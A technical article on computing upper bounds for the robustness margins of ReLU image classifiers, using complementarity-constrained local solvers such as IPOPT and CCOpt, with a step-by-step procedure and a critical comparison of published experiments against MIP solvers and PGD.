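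CCOpt can switch to an active-set method after an interior-point solve. On a power-grid problem with 42,960 variables and 2,220 complementarity pairs, Pozharskiy and colleagues took 6.1 seconds to find a rough solution with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. The active-set stage took another 23.3 seconds and made the products of the pairs exactly zero. For a neural network, a forward pass also makes them exactly zero, with much less computation. The active-set stage would still be useful for checking whether the solver has stopped at a point from which the margin can fall.

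Chehade and colleagues use a related combination. After the local solve, they fix the on and off neurons in their current states and solve a small MIP with binary variables only for the biactive ones. The combined method was up to six times as fast as the full MIP. Its answer is globally optimal only among inputs that keep the fixed neurons in those states.

### Interior-point solvers for MPCCs

An interior-point method reduces its barrier parameter $\mu$ step by step, so it can reduce $\varepsilon$ at the same time instead of solving a sequence of problems. *An Interior Point Method for Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints (MPCCs)*, by Raghunathan and Biegler, does this. The relaxation guarantees a strict interior, and setting $\varepsilon = \mu$ worked best in their tests. Close to a strongly stationary point, and under further regularity conditions, the method converges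 quadratically, so the error is roughly squared at each step. According to Pozharskiy and colleagues, no implementation remains available.

In *Interior Methods for Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (2004), Leyffer, López-Calva and Nocedal combine the barrier with a penalty on the products. They prove convergence to strongly stationary points under standard assumptions and use examples to argue that the solver must adapt the penalty as it runs. The commercial solver Knitro implements this method. Pozharskiy and colleagues describe the general guarantee as convergence to a weaker kind of stationary point.

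CCOpt offers both approaches. It extends MadNLP and has interfaces for Julia, Python, Matlab and C++. By default, it sets

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + 10^{-6}} ,$$

which stays close to 1 until $\mu$ approaches 0.001 and then falls quickly. This is the rule that found the best of the three minima on qpec-200-2.

CCOpt also avoids some of the repeated matrix factorizations that MPCCs cause. The multiplier of a relaxed product appears off the diagonal of the Hessian and can give the KKT matrix the wrong number of negative eigenvalues. A standard solver then adds a multiple of the identity and factorizes again, possibly several times. CCOpt first limits the off-diagonal entries for each pair. This is enough for well-posed LPCCs, so CCOpt needs at most two factorizations per iteration on them. The margin problem over an $\ell_\infty$ ball is an LPCC because everything in it except the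 products is linear. The saving could be substantial for large full-space models.

On MacMPEC, power-grid and control problems, CCOpt was often about ten times as fast as other methods, including commercial solvers. None of these benchmarks contains a neural network. Neural networks have much denser constraints than power grids, so the speedup may not carry over.

*Randomized Branch Methods with Inexact Subproblems for Bouligand Stationarity* (2026) presents methods specifically for LPCCs. They search for points from which no first-order move lowers the objective, without solving a full mixed-integer problem. The paper's experiments use them in place of Gurobi inside MPECopt, an active-set solver for general MPCCs. The methods could in principle also run directly on a network's margin problem.

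For someone who already uses IPOPT, the published settings are a reasonable starting point:

| Work | Product constraint | IPOPT settings |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | $\sum pq \le 0$ | default options |
| Chehade and colleagues | $pq \le 10^{-5}$ for each neuron | none given |
| Li and colleagues | $pq \le \varepsilon$ for each neuron, $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | `warm_start_init_point=yes` for repeated solves |
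| Pozharskiy and colleagues, for comparison with CCOpt | $pq \le \varepsilon$, starting at 1 and divided by 10 after each solve | adaptive barrier with a quality function, linear solver MA27 |

The warm-start option lets IPOPT reuse the variables and multipliers from a previous solve. Li and colleagues needed it because they solve many versions of a problem that differ only in a few fixed neurons, and in a representative case it made each solve two to five times as fast. Without it, IPOPT moves starting values away from their bounds. An exact forward pass sets one variable of every pair to zero, which is its bound, so IPOPT would start from a different point even if given the exact pass.

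The method in the last row of the table uses nine solves to go from $\varepsilon = 1$ to $10^{-8}$. This takes more computation than a single solve at a small $\varepsilon$, but it is the only one of the four methods that uses the smoothing to look for a better minimum. Whether it is more useful than nine separate solves from different starting points probably depends on the network.

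## Computing an upper bound step by step

The procedure below takes a trained ReLU classifier and one correctly classified input, and returns an upper bound on $f^*$. Steps 1 to 4 build the model. Steps 5 to 9 search it for a low margin and can be repeated for as long as time allows.

### Step 1: Choose the wrong class

*Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) is a worked example with code from GAMS, the company behind the GAMSPy package. It targets the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score on the clean image. This is a sensible first choice, but the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach.

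The choice of target class can matter a lot. A tutorial for MIPVerify, a Julia package that solves the mixed-integer version of the problem, uses an image of a 7. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that makes the network classify the image as an 8 is 0.104, while a change of 0.046 is enough for a 9. When the tutorial allows any of the nine wrong classes, the smallest change is again 0.046.

A local solver could also handle all classes at once by encoding the largest wrong score as a maximum, but this would add complementarity pairs. Nine separate solves are simpler, differ only in their objective and can run in parallel. The forward pass in step 7 gives all ten scores, so each returned input can improve the bounds for all nine margins.

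### Step 2: Bound the neurons

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find limits on each neuron's input. If the previous layer's outputs lie between $\hat l$ and $\hat u$, then

$$l = W_+\hat l + W_-\hat u + b, \qquad u = W_+\hat u + W_-\hat l + b,$$

where $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Applying the ReLU to $l$ and $u$ gives the limits for the next layer. Over a box of inputs, the first layer's bounds are exact. Later ones become looser, because the formula ignores the fact that all neurons in a layer depend on the same input.

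Li and colleagues use α-CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network instead of fixed intervals. On their MNIST network at radius 0.1, α-CROWN took 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 1.36 seconds for the local solve. Yang and colleagues solve two optimization problems per neuron, one to maximize $p$ and one to maximize $q$, and ignore all other neurons in the same and later layers. By default, MIPVerify solves mixed-integer programs for these bounds, with a limit of 20 seconds each. This much computation can be worthwhile before a long exact search, but rarely before a local solve that takes a second.

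Stable neurons then need no product constraint, and those that are always off can drop out of the model.

### Step 3: Write the allowed set

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the radius and the pixel range combine into one pair of bounds per pixel:

$$\max(0,\ x_{0,i} - \delta) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \min(1,\ x_{0,i} + \delta).$$

An $\ell_1$ ball needs two auxiliary variables per pixel,

$$x - x_0 = d^+ - d^-, \qquad d^+, d^- \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i (d^+_i + d^-_i) \le \delta,$$

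and an $\ell_2$ ball needs the constraint $\sum_i (x_i - x_{0,i})^2 \le \delta^2$. The squared form is better for the solver because the length itself has no derivative at $x_0$.

In the minimum-distance problem, the same expressions become the objective, which is the sum of the $d^+_i$ and $d^-_i$ for $\ell_1$, the squared length for $\ell_2$, or a single variable $t$ with $-t \le x_i - x_{0,i} \le t$ for every pixel for $\ell_\infty$. For the change from 7 to 9, MIPVerify finds minimum distances of 4.64 in $\ell_1$, 0.705 in $\ell_2$ and 0.046 in $\ell_\infty$. For $\ell_2$, the solver outputs the squared distance, 0.498.

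The minimum-distance problem doesn't initially limit the distance from $x_0$, so step 2 must compute the neuron bounds from the pixel range alone. If an adversarial example at distance $D$ is already known, adding the limit $\|x - x_0\| \le D$ tightens these bounds without excluding any better solution. In the MIPVerify tutorial, a limit of 0.05 cut the total time from 41 to 14 seconds. With a limit of 0.03, the solver proved that no solution exists, whereas a local solver cannot prove this by failing to find a feasible point.

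Further constraints can make the changes more realistic. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring neighboring pixels to change by similar amounts, and MIPVerify can restrict the change to a blur. If the input also stays in the original ball, the resulting margin is still a valid upper bound for that ball.

Normalization is an easy place for mistakes. The network in the GAMS example expects pixels from which 0.1307 has been subtracted and which have then been divided by 0.3081. A radius of 0.1 in ordinary pixel values is therefore 0.325 in the network's units, and the range from 0 to 1 becomes −0.424 to 2.821. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, one can also fold the normalization into the first layer,

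$$W^{(1)}\,\frac{x - m\mathbf 1}{s} + b^{(1)} = \frac{W^{(1)}}{s}\,x + \Bigl(b^{(1)} - \frac{m}{s}\,W^{(1)}\mathbf 1\Bigr),$$

and keep $x$ in ordinary pixel values throughout.

### Step 4: Add the complementarity constraints

Each unstable neuron gets its pair $p$, $q$, one linear equation and one product constraint. The margin can go directly into the objective.

For MNIST, Li and colleagues use a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten outputs. If 40 of the 100 hidden neurons are unstable, 30 are always on and 30 are always off, the problem has $784 + 2 \cdot 40 + 30 = 894$ variables, $40 + 30 = 70$ linear equations and 40 products. The table compares this problem with models that treat all 100 neurons as unstable. Its counts are for an $\ell_\infty$ ball and leave out bounds on single variables.

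| Model | Variables | Linear constraints | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unstable neurons | 894 | 70 | 40 |
| 100 unstable neurons | 984 | 100 | 100 |
| MathOptAI.jl, all neurons | 1,094 | 210 | 100 |
| GAMSPy example, all neurons | 1,779 | 995 | 100 |

The MathOptAI.jl model, as Dowson and colleagues give it, is larger because it keeps each neuron's input as a third variable and adds ten variables for the scores. The GAMS model has separate variables for the change to each pixel and for the normalized pixel. Folding the normalization into the first layer would remove 784 variables and 784 equations. The mixed-integer version of the GAMS model adds one variable for each ReLU, for a total of 1,879.

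Comparing the model's scores with the real network's on a few inputs before the first solve catches transposed weight matrices, a different pixel order and missing normalization. These mistakes can otherwise look like solver errors.

### Step 5: Choose a start and fill in the neurons

The solver's starting point needs values for all variables, not just the pixels. One forward pass gives these values: $p = \max(0, z)$ and $q = \max(0, -z)$ for every unstable neuron, and $\hat z = z$ for every neuron that is always on. Yang and colleagues complete their starting points this way, so the solver doesn't have to search for a feasible point. The GAMS code sets only the change to the image and leaves the rest to the solver.

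| Start | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | costs nothing | gives only one run |
| PGD result | already gives a good bound | may keep the solver near the minimum that PGD found |
| Random or Sobol points | give as many runs as needed | often have similar activation patterns |
| Training image of the target class | feasible for the minimum-distance problem | usually far from the original image |

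A Sobol sequence spreads points more evenly through a box than random draws do. The GAMS example generates 1,024 Sobol points and scales each coordinate to between −0.1 and 0.1. Most background pixels in MNIST images are exactly 0, so about half of the changes proposed for those pixels would make them negative. Scaling the points to the bounds from step 3 avoids this.

In many dimensions, such points usually change a neuron's input much less than the ball allows. For a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of equal size $a$, the ball allows a change of up to $784\,a\delta$, but a random point in the box typically changes the input by only about $16\,a\delta$, and a random corner by $28\,a\delta$. Most neurons therefore stay in the state they have at the clean input, so these points give similar starts. Running PGD briefly from each random point, and starting the solver where PGD stops, probably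 gives more varied starts.

For the minimum-distance problem, the clean input is infeasible because its margin is positive, so Yang and colleagues start from a digit that the network assigns to the target class. Bisection along the straight line from that digit to the original image finds a closer starting point and takes a few forward passes.

By default, IPOPT moves starting values to at least 0.01 from a one-sided bound, according to COIN-OR's *Ipopt Options*, so every zero among the $p$ and $q$ becomes 0.01. For a pixel with an allowed range of width 0.2, the shift is 0.002. The options `bound_push` and `bound_frac` control this distance, and the GAMS solver manual recommends changing them to get IPOPT to accept a known solution.

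If the solver begins with a large $\varepsilon$ in $pq \le \varepsilon$, there is a way to avoid most zeros from the outset. One runs the forward pass with the smoothed ReLU,

$$p = \frac{z + \sqrt{z^2 + 2\varepsilon}}{2}, \qquad q = p - z,$$

and passes each $p$ on to the next layer. All linear equations then hold, $p$ and $q$ are positive, and their product is $\varepsilon/2$, safely below the limit. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, the running example starts at $p_1 = q_2 = 1$ and $q_1 = p_2 = 0.5$.

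### Step 6: Solve

IPOPT's default tolerance is $10^{-8}$, and its default limit is 3,000 iterations. It also stops when 15 iterations in a row meet a looser "acceptable" standard. In a badly scaled problem, a point that meets this standard can violate constraints by up to 0.01.

The solver doesn't have to finish. IPOPT can call a user's function during the solve and stops if that function returns false, according to COIN-OR. If the function carries out step 7 on the current $x$, the solve can end as soon as an iterate is adversarial. The function can also store the best input so far, in case the solver later fails. Yang and colleagues keep the best feasible point when IPOPT doesn't converge. For an upper bound, the neuron variables don't have to be feasible, because the forward pass recomputes them.

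### Step 7: Project the input and run the network

Only $x$ matters from here on. It may lie slightly outside the allowed set, because IPOPT widens the bounds while solving and by default doesn't move the final point back inside the original ones. Setting `honor_original_bounds=yes` makes it do so. The default can differ between interfaces. For example, AIMMS's *Honor Original Bounds* lists "yes" as the default for that modeling system.

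It is safest to project in any case. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each pixel to the bounds from step 3. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls, one can clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and then, if the change is still too large, shrink it:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{\delta}{\|x - x_0\|}\,(x - x_0).$$

The result isn't always the nearest allowed point, but it is an allowed point, which is all that an upper bound requires.

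The original network then runs on this $x$ in inference mode, which turns off training features such as dropout. The margin from this forward pass is the upper bound to record, rather than the solver's objective. The GAMS loop stops when the solver's objective is negative, but testing the forward-pass margin would be safer.

In the minimum-distance problem, the solution normally lies where the margin is zero, so a tiny error can leave the original label unchanged. Requiring $f(x) \le -0.001$ instead of $f(x) \le 0$ allows for such an error. The confidence factor of 1.2 that Yang and colleagues use has the same effect because it requires a score difference of at least $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$. If the forward pass confirms the wrong label, the distance from $x$ to $x_0$ is the upper bound on $\rho^*$.

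### Step 8: Solve the linear program for the final pattern

This optional step removes solver error and may find a lower margin in the same linear region. The forward pass shows which neurons are on. Let $D^{(k)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. As long as the pattern stays the same, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, $z^{(k)} = A^{(k)}x + c^{(k)}$, with $A^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$, $c^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$ and

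$$A^{(k)} = W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}A^{(k-1)}, \qquad c^{(k)} = W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}c^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}.$$

The linear program minimizes the margin $(A^{(L)}_y - A^{(L)}_w)\,x + c^{(L)}_y - c^{(L)}_w$ over the allowed set, subject to

$$A^{(k)}_j x + c^{(k)}_j \ge 0 \ \text{ if neuron } j \text{ is on}, \qquad A^{(k)}_j x + c^{(k)}_j \le 0 \ \text{ if it is off}.$$

Only unstable neurons need these inequalities. With an $\ell_\infty$ ball and 40 unstable neurons, the network above gives a program with 784 variables and 40 constraints. Since the current $x$ is feasible, the result can't be worse than the margin from step 7, apart from rounding. The new input then goes through step 7.

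Li and colleagues prove that, under a standard constraint qualification, a local solution without biactive neurons is the global minimum for its activation pattern. Such a solution is simple to check when the inputs lie in an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The network is affine near the solution, so each pixel must be at its lower limit if the margin's derivative with respect to that pixel is positive, and at its upper limit if the derivative is negative. If a pixel with a nonzero derivative lies strictly between its limits, the solver has stopped too early or a neuron is biactive.

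With $k$ biactive neurons, up to $2^k$ activation patterns meet at the point, and the margin may fall further in one of the other patterns. Solving a linear program for each pattern is manageable for four neurons (16 programs) but tedious for ten (1,024). If a linear program's solution lies where a neuron's input is zero, one can switch that neuron and solve again to see whether the margin falls further in the next region.

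### Step 9: Repeat from other starts

The bound is the lowest forward-pass margin from any run, including the clean input and the PGD result. The search can stop at the first negative margin if the aim is only to find an adversarial example, but it should continue if the aim is a tight bound.

One solve in the GAMS example took 0.31 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, so 1,024 starts would take about five minutes. The example's only test of repeated starts used a different network and found an adversarial example on the second start. The final $x$ for one wrong class is also a reasonable starting point for the next wrong class.

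### The running example from two starts

The table shows steps 5 to 9 for the running example, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and IPOPT's default relaxation of the bounds. We assume that the solver moves downhill from each start.

| Step | Start at $x = 0.5$ | Start at $x = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Forward pass | $p_1 = q_2 = 0.5$, $q_1 = p_2 = 0$, margin 0.3 | $q_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, $p_1 = q_2 = 0$, margin 0.1 |
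| 6. Solver's result | $x = 1.00000001$, margin 0.099988 | $x = -1.00000001$, margin −0.300012 |
| 7. Clipping and forward pass | $x = 1$, margin 0.1 | $x = -1$, margin −0.3 |
| 8. Linear program | minimize $0.5 - 0.4x$ for $0 \le x \le 1$: 0.1 | minimize $0.5 + 0.8x$ for $-1 \le x \le 0$: −0.3 |
| 9. Decision | inconclusive, try another start | adversarial example, stop |

The linear program can't find the adversarial example that the first run missed. It confirms that 0.1 is the smallest margin with the first neuron on and the second off, but the adversarial example has the first off and the second on. At $x = 1$ neither neuron is biactive, so there is no neighboring region to try.

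### Failures and remedies

A failed solve can still give a bound, so step 7 is worth running on the last $x$ whatever message the solver prints.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT reaches its iteration limit | growing multipliers, or kinks in a gray-box model | use a larger $\varepsilon$ first and then reduce it, or change the start |
| The solver's margin is clearly lower than the forward pass | loose complementarity or too large an $\varepsilon$ | reduce $\varepsilon$ and solve again from the same $x$ |
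| The solver's margin is clearly higher than the forward pass | often a modeling error | compare the model and the network at fixed inputs |
| "Restoration Failed!" | degenerate constraints or wrong derivatives | fill in all neurons by a forward pass, use a larger $\varepsilon$, check the derivatives |
| "Converged to a point of local infeasibility" | the solver is stuck away from the network's equations | start from another forward pass |
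| "Error in step computation!" | invalid numbers in the derivatives, or degenerate constraints | set `check_derivatives_for_naninf=yes` |
| Many neurons with both $p$ and $q$ near zero | the point lies where several linear regions meet | shift the start slightly, or try neighboring patterns in step 8 |
| $x$ lies outside the ball | relaxed bounds, or a radius in the wrong units | project; if the excess is far above $10^{-8}$, check the normalization |
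| "Search Direction is becoming Too Small" | bad scaling, or no further accuracy is possible | run step 7, then rescale the neurons if necessary |

In its restoration phase, IPOPT ignores the objective and tries only to reduce the constraint violation. COIN-OR lists a violated constraint qualification as one reason this phase can fail, and complementarity constraints always violate the usual qualification. In the fixed-radius problem, every allowed input has a completion, so a local infeasibility message can't mean that the whole problem is infeasible unless the neuron bounds are wrong. Wrong bounds can exclude some or all of these completions.

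Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can correct bad scaling without changing the network's output. Since $\operatorname{ReLU}(cz) = c\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. With $c = 1/\max(u, -l)$, both $p$ and $q$ stay between 0 and 1. IPOPT's own scaling is less thorough because, by default, it scales only functions whose gradient exceeds 100 at the starting point.

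### Margins close to zero

The solver usually works in double precision, while the network may run in single or half precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, stress that the deployed network is a different function from the one in the equations. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can change between runs on parallel hardware.

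Rounding can turn a slightly negative margin into zero or a positive number. Between 8 and 16, neighboring numbers are about 0.000001 apart in single precision and about 0.008 apart in half precision. If two scores near 10 differ by 0.003, they may round to the same half-precision number, and the predicted class then depends on how the software breaks ties. Rounding in earlier layers adds further error.

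*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common exchange formats for networks hide the number types and numerical optimizations of the final system. Its example is the activation SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but decreases in places in 32-bit arithmetic.

The final check should therefore use the deployed software, hardware and precision. Szász and colleagues set the same condition for any search for adversarial examples that is meant to cover the deployed network. Before the final check, one should convert the input to the network's number format and confirm that it still lies in the ball, because rounding during the conversion can move it outside. If the output varies between runs, one should repeat the final check several times with the batch sizes used in practice.

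A barely negative margin, such as −0.000001, is often avoidable. The solver can continue until the margin is below, say, −0.01, or restart from another point. If no run reaches that margin, the result should be reported with the precision and software in which the wrong class wins.

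## How close the bounds come to the true minimum

The procedure returns an upper bound on $f^*$ but doesn't show how far above $f^*$ that bound lies. Measuring the gap requires an exact solver, so the evidence comes from networks small enough for mixed-integer programming. Three groups have run a local solver on the complementarity encoding and an exact solver on the same problems: Yang and colleagues (2021), GAMS (November 2025), and Li and colleagues (February 2026).

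### Three experiments

Yang and colleagues solved the minimum-distance problem for ten MNIST classifiers they had trained, each with one or two hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons and a test accuracy of 96–98%. For each network, they took 100 training digits and looked for the image nearest to each, in $\ell_2$ distance, that the network classifies as a zero with at least 1.2 times the probability of any other digit. They gave the MIP to the commercial solver CPLEX, and both the MPCC and the embedded network, a gray box, to IPOPT. Each run started from a digit that the network already classified as a zero.

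The other two groups fixed the radius and minimized the margin. GAMS, which sells the software it tested, trained 30 MNIST networks with one to five hidden layers but attacked only one image, with the runner-up as the target class. Li and colleagues used one MNIST network with 97% accuracy and one network with 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Their preprint is dated 4 February 2026 and seems not to have been revised since.

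| | Yang and colleagues | GAMS | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimized | $\ell_2$ distance | margin, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1 | margin, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Networks | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Most hidden neurons | 200 | 300 | 512 |
| Images per network | 100 | 1 | 10 (MNIST), 100 (CIFAR-10) |
| Local solver | IPOPT | CONOPT | IPOPT |
| Exact solver and time limit | CPLEX, 3,600 s | CPLEX, 4,000 s | Gurobi, 2,500 s |

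All these networks are fully connected, and none of the three groups mentions adversarial training.

### Problems with a proved minimum

The table shows seven of the ten networks that Yang and colleagues tested. The second column counts the digits for which CPLEX proved it had found the nearest image. The other columns give the average time and objective value.

| Hidden layers | Proved, of 100 | MIP | MPCC | Embedded network |
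|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.8 s, 1.79 | 0.3 s, 1.80 | 35.5 s, 14.67 |
| 40 | 100 | 76.9 s, 1.75 | 1.5 s, 1.77 | 28.4 s, 8.64 |
| 20, 20 | 100 | 106.1 s, 1.20 | 0.8 s, 1.22 | 26.6 s, 4.04 |
| 60 | 52 | 2,302 s, 1.85 | 4.8 s, 1.87 | 31.8 s, 1.91 |
| 40, 40 | 16 | 3,100 s, 1.90 | 4.4 s, 1.77 | 38.8 s, 19.97 |
| 60, 60 | 5 | 3,513 s, 6.85 | 14.3 s, 1.88 | 29.8 s, 12.61 |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 3,600 s, 54.83 | 57.0 s, 1.78 | 35.1 s, 1.83 |

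Only the first three rows compare the local solver with the true minimum for every digit. In those rows, the solver's average is 0.6% to 1.7% too high. These values are almost certainly squared distances, although the problem as stated minimizes the distance itself. One of the averages is 54.83, but two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can't be more than 28 apart. Measured as distance, the excess is about half as large, so it stays below 1%.

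An average excess of 1% could mean that every digit's bound was 1% too high, or that 99 bounds were exact and one was twice the true minimum. Yang and colleagues don't report results for each digit. They call differences of this size essentially imperceptible in the images.

GAMS lists every result. CPLEX finished on 23 of the 30 networks, and on all 23 the local solver's margin has the same sign as the true minimum. Eleven of these margins match the minimum to five decimal places, and seven more are within 0.1 of it. The two largest gaps occur on the two smallest networks with a single hidden layer. CONOPT returned 5.09 on the network with ten neurons, where the true minimum was 3.89, and 1.04 on the one with 20 neurons, where the minimum was 0.50. CPLEX solved each of these in less than 0.2 seconds, so using a local solver had no advantage there.

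In the MNIST results of Li and colleagues, the gap between each bound and $f^*$ changes with the radius. The table gives the average gap over ten images. The first three methods are forms of bound propagation, as in step 2 of the procedure, and give certified lower bounds.

| Method | Bound | Gap at radius 0.01 | Gap at radius 0.1 | Time at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | lower | 2.57 | 68.01 | 0.003 s |
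| CROWN | lower | 0.47 | 42.73 | 0.002 s |
| α-CROWN | lower | 0.47 | 35.53 | 0.11 s |
| Local solve | upper | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 1.36 s |

At radius 0.1, the local solver's average gap is about 4% of $|f^*|$, and the MIP took 161 seconds on average. The gap is averaged over only ten images, so nine exact results and one bad local minimum with a gap of 4.3 would give the same average.

The comparison with bound propagation mainly shows how loose the certified bounds are at the larger radius. It is a poor test of the local solver, because bound propagation gives lower bounds on $f^*$ and the solver gives upper bounds. PGD or the margin of the clean image would be a more useful baseline for an upper bound, but Li and colleagues report neither for MNIST.

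On CIFAR-10 the average gaps were 0.0005 at radius 0.01 and 0.003 at radius 0.03. These figures are uncertain because many of the MIP runs reached the 2,500-second limit before Gurobi had proved its answer optimal, so the reference value for those images may be only an upper bound. Li and colleagues also take the absolute value of the difference, which would count a local result below the reference value as an error. For the unfinished runs, the gap therefore probably measures agreement with the best answer Gurobi had found.

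### Problems the exact solver could not finish

On the larger networks of Yang and colleagues, the local solver IPOPT reached much lower bounds than CPLEX did on the MIP. On the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, IPOPT took 57 seconds on average and reached a bound of 1.78, while CPLEX used its full hour and reached 54.83. Most of the difference comes from the 58 of 100 cases in which CPLEX didn't improve on the digit it started from. The local solver therefore finds close adversarial images where this MIP doesn't, but the comparison doesn't measure how much closer the nearest adversarial image is than the one IPOPT found.

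On the network with two layers of 40 neurons, the MPCC has the lower average, 1.77 against 1.90, but Yang and colleagues report that the MIP almost always gave the better solution. A few MIP runs must have ended with very poor solutions and raised the average. The order is clear on the three largest networks, where CPLEX gave the best solution in only 13 of 300 cases.

The embedded network was less reliable. IPOPT took about half a minute regardless of network size, but it failed to find a feasible solution in about 5% of cases. Excluding the six failures on the 40-neuron network lowers its average from 8.64 to 1.77, the same as for the MPCC. On the network with layers of 60 and 60, every run counted as feasible, but the average was still 12.61.

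Results from the same paper suggest that local solvers may miss the global optimum more often when networks are deeper. In its oil-well problems, networks predict pressures and flows, and the solver maximizes oil production. Yang and colleagues fixed the pipeline switches in ten random ways to obtain problems without binary decisions. With shallow networks, IPOPT found the global optimum all ten times. With deeper networks that had the same total of 520 ReLUs, CPLEX found no feasible solution within an hour. The MPCC and the embedded version each found the higher production in five of the ten problems, and the MPCC's result was up to 5% below the embedded version's, so at least some of these local optima were not global.

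GAMS had seven unfinished MIPs, and all four disagreements about the sign of the margin fall among them:

| Network | CPLEX after 4,000 s | CONOPT | CONOPT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 40 | −1.96 | 5.49 | 0.34 s |
| 4 layers of 60 | 7.56 | −1.82 | 1.23 s |
| 5 layers of 50 | 14.42 | −1.78 | 0.92 s |
| 5 layers of 60 | 5.56 | −3.79 | 1.63 s |

The positive values that GAMS describes as bounds for the MIP are the margins of the best inputs CPLEX had found, so they are upper bounds on $f^*$. CONOPT found inputs with smaller margins, so these values can't be lower bounds, and they are looser upper bounds than CONOPT's. In the last three rows, CONOPT took less than two seconds to find an adversarial example that CPLEX had not found after more than an hour.

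The local solver missed a known attack in only one case, the network with four layers of 40 neurons. It returned a margin of 5.49, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the image was safe. When GAMS solved the same model again from Sobol points, the second run gave a negative margin and the fifth reached −1.96277, the value from CPLEX. All of this took less than five seconds.

CPLEX ran out of time on this network, so nobody has proved that −1.96 is the minimum. The match between two very different methods makes it plausible. But this is only one image and one network, and others could need many more starts.

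### How the exact solver's time grows

In the GAMS experiment, the median time was 0.227 seconds for the local solver and 12.12 seconds for the MIP. The means were 0.413 and 1,004 seconds. The seven MIP runs that stopped at the time limit account for 93% of the MIP's mean, which would be higher if they had continued.

Depth matters as well as the number of neurons. The table compares three of the networks, each with 120 hidden neurons in total.

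| Arrangement | MIP | Local solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 60 | 61 s | 0.31 s |
| 3 layers of 40 | 124 s | 0.27 s |
| 4 layers of 30 | 782 s | 0.49 s |

Li and colleagues plot solve time against the number of binary variables, which in their model equals the number of unstable neurons. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images, with up to roughly 180 binary variables, the local solver finished within 30 seconds. The MIP took a few milliseconds on some images and exceeded the 2,500-second limit on others. Above about 120 binary variables, it was typically a hundred times slower than the local solver. With few binary variables, the MIP was sometimes faster, and it gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to prefer a local solve for those images. Li and colleagues recommend their method for problems with at least a few hundred binary variables, which is somewhat more than in the cases they describe.

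These ratios depend on how the MIP is prepared. Tjeng and colleagues found that tight neuron bounds can make a MIP hundreds of times faster to solve, and Li and colleagues computed such bounds with α-CROWN before each MIP. The GAMS models have a binary variable for every ReLU, including any that never switch. The minimum-distance problem of Yang and colleagues lets pixels move over their full range, which makes the bounds loose. In both cases, the speedup over a well-prepared MIP is probably smaller.

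### The comparison with PGD

An exact solver is the right reference for measuring the gap, but someone who only wants an upper bound would normally use PGD. Li and colleagues compare the two on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images:

| Radius | Method | "Upper bounding rate" | Average gap | Average relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | PGD | 21% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | Local solver | 100% | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
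| 0.03 | PGD | 42% | 0.204 | 5.781 |
| 0.03 | Local solver | 100% | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The paper doesn't make clear what the rates measure. It defines the rate as the share of cases with an optimal upper bound, but it explains PGD's low rate by saying that PGD gives no valid upper bound when it finds no counterexample. This is wrong, because any point in the ball gives a valid upper bound, even one that isn't a counterexample.

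The rates of 21% and 42% are probably the shares of images on which PGD found an adversarial example. A larger radius can only make an attack easier, so this share should rise with the radius, as it does. The share of exactly optimal bounds would more likely fall, because a larger ball contains more linear regions. The local solver's 100% seems to be the share of images for which it returned any bound, and PGD would also score 100% by that measure.

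Li and colleagues don't report how many adversarial examples the local solver found, a number that would settle the question. They also don't say whether the 100 images include any that the network misclassifies without any change. The network's accuracy is 57%, so there could be around 40 of those.

The gaps are better evidence. They average 0.17 or 0.2 for PGD and 0.003 or less for the local solver, which suggests that PGD often stopped well above the minimum. The relative gap of 5.781 adds nothing to this, because it divides by $|f^*|$, so a few images with a minimum close to zero can dominate the average. For example, a gap of 0.2 with $f^* = 0.01$ gives a relative gap of 20. The perturbation radii mentioned in the abstract span up to three orders of magnitude, but the reported comparison with PGD covers only radii of 0.01 and 0.03.

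Time is the larger problem. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, which suggests a short run from a single start, though Li and colleagues give neither the number of steps nor the number of restarts. If a method reaches the best minimum from a random start with probability $s$, and each run takes $t$ seconds, it needs

$$\frac{t}{s}$$

seconds on average. A local solve of 2 seconds costs as much as 1,000 such PGD runs, and one of 30 seconds as much as 15,000. For the local solver to win at 2 seconds, its chance of success per run would have to be more than 1,000 times PGD's. In the running example, PGD finds the adversarial example from half of all starting points, so ten random starts fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts. A fair test would give both methods the same time and let PGD restart. Li and colleagues report no such test.

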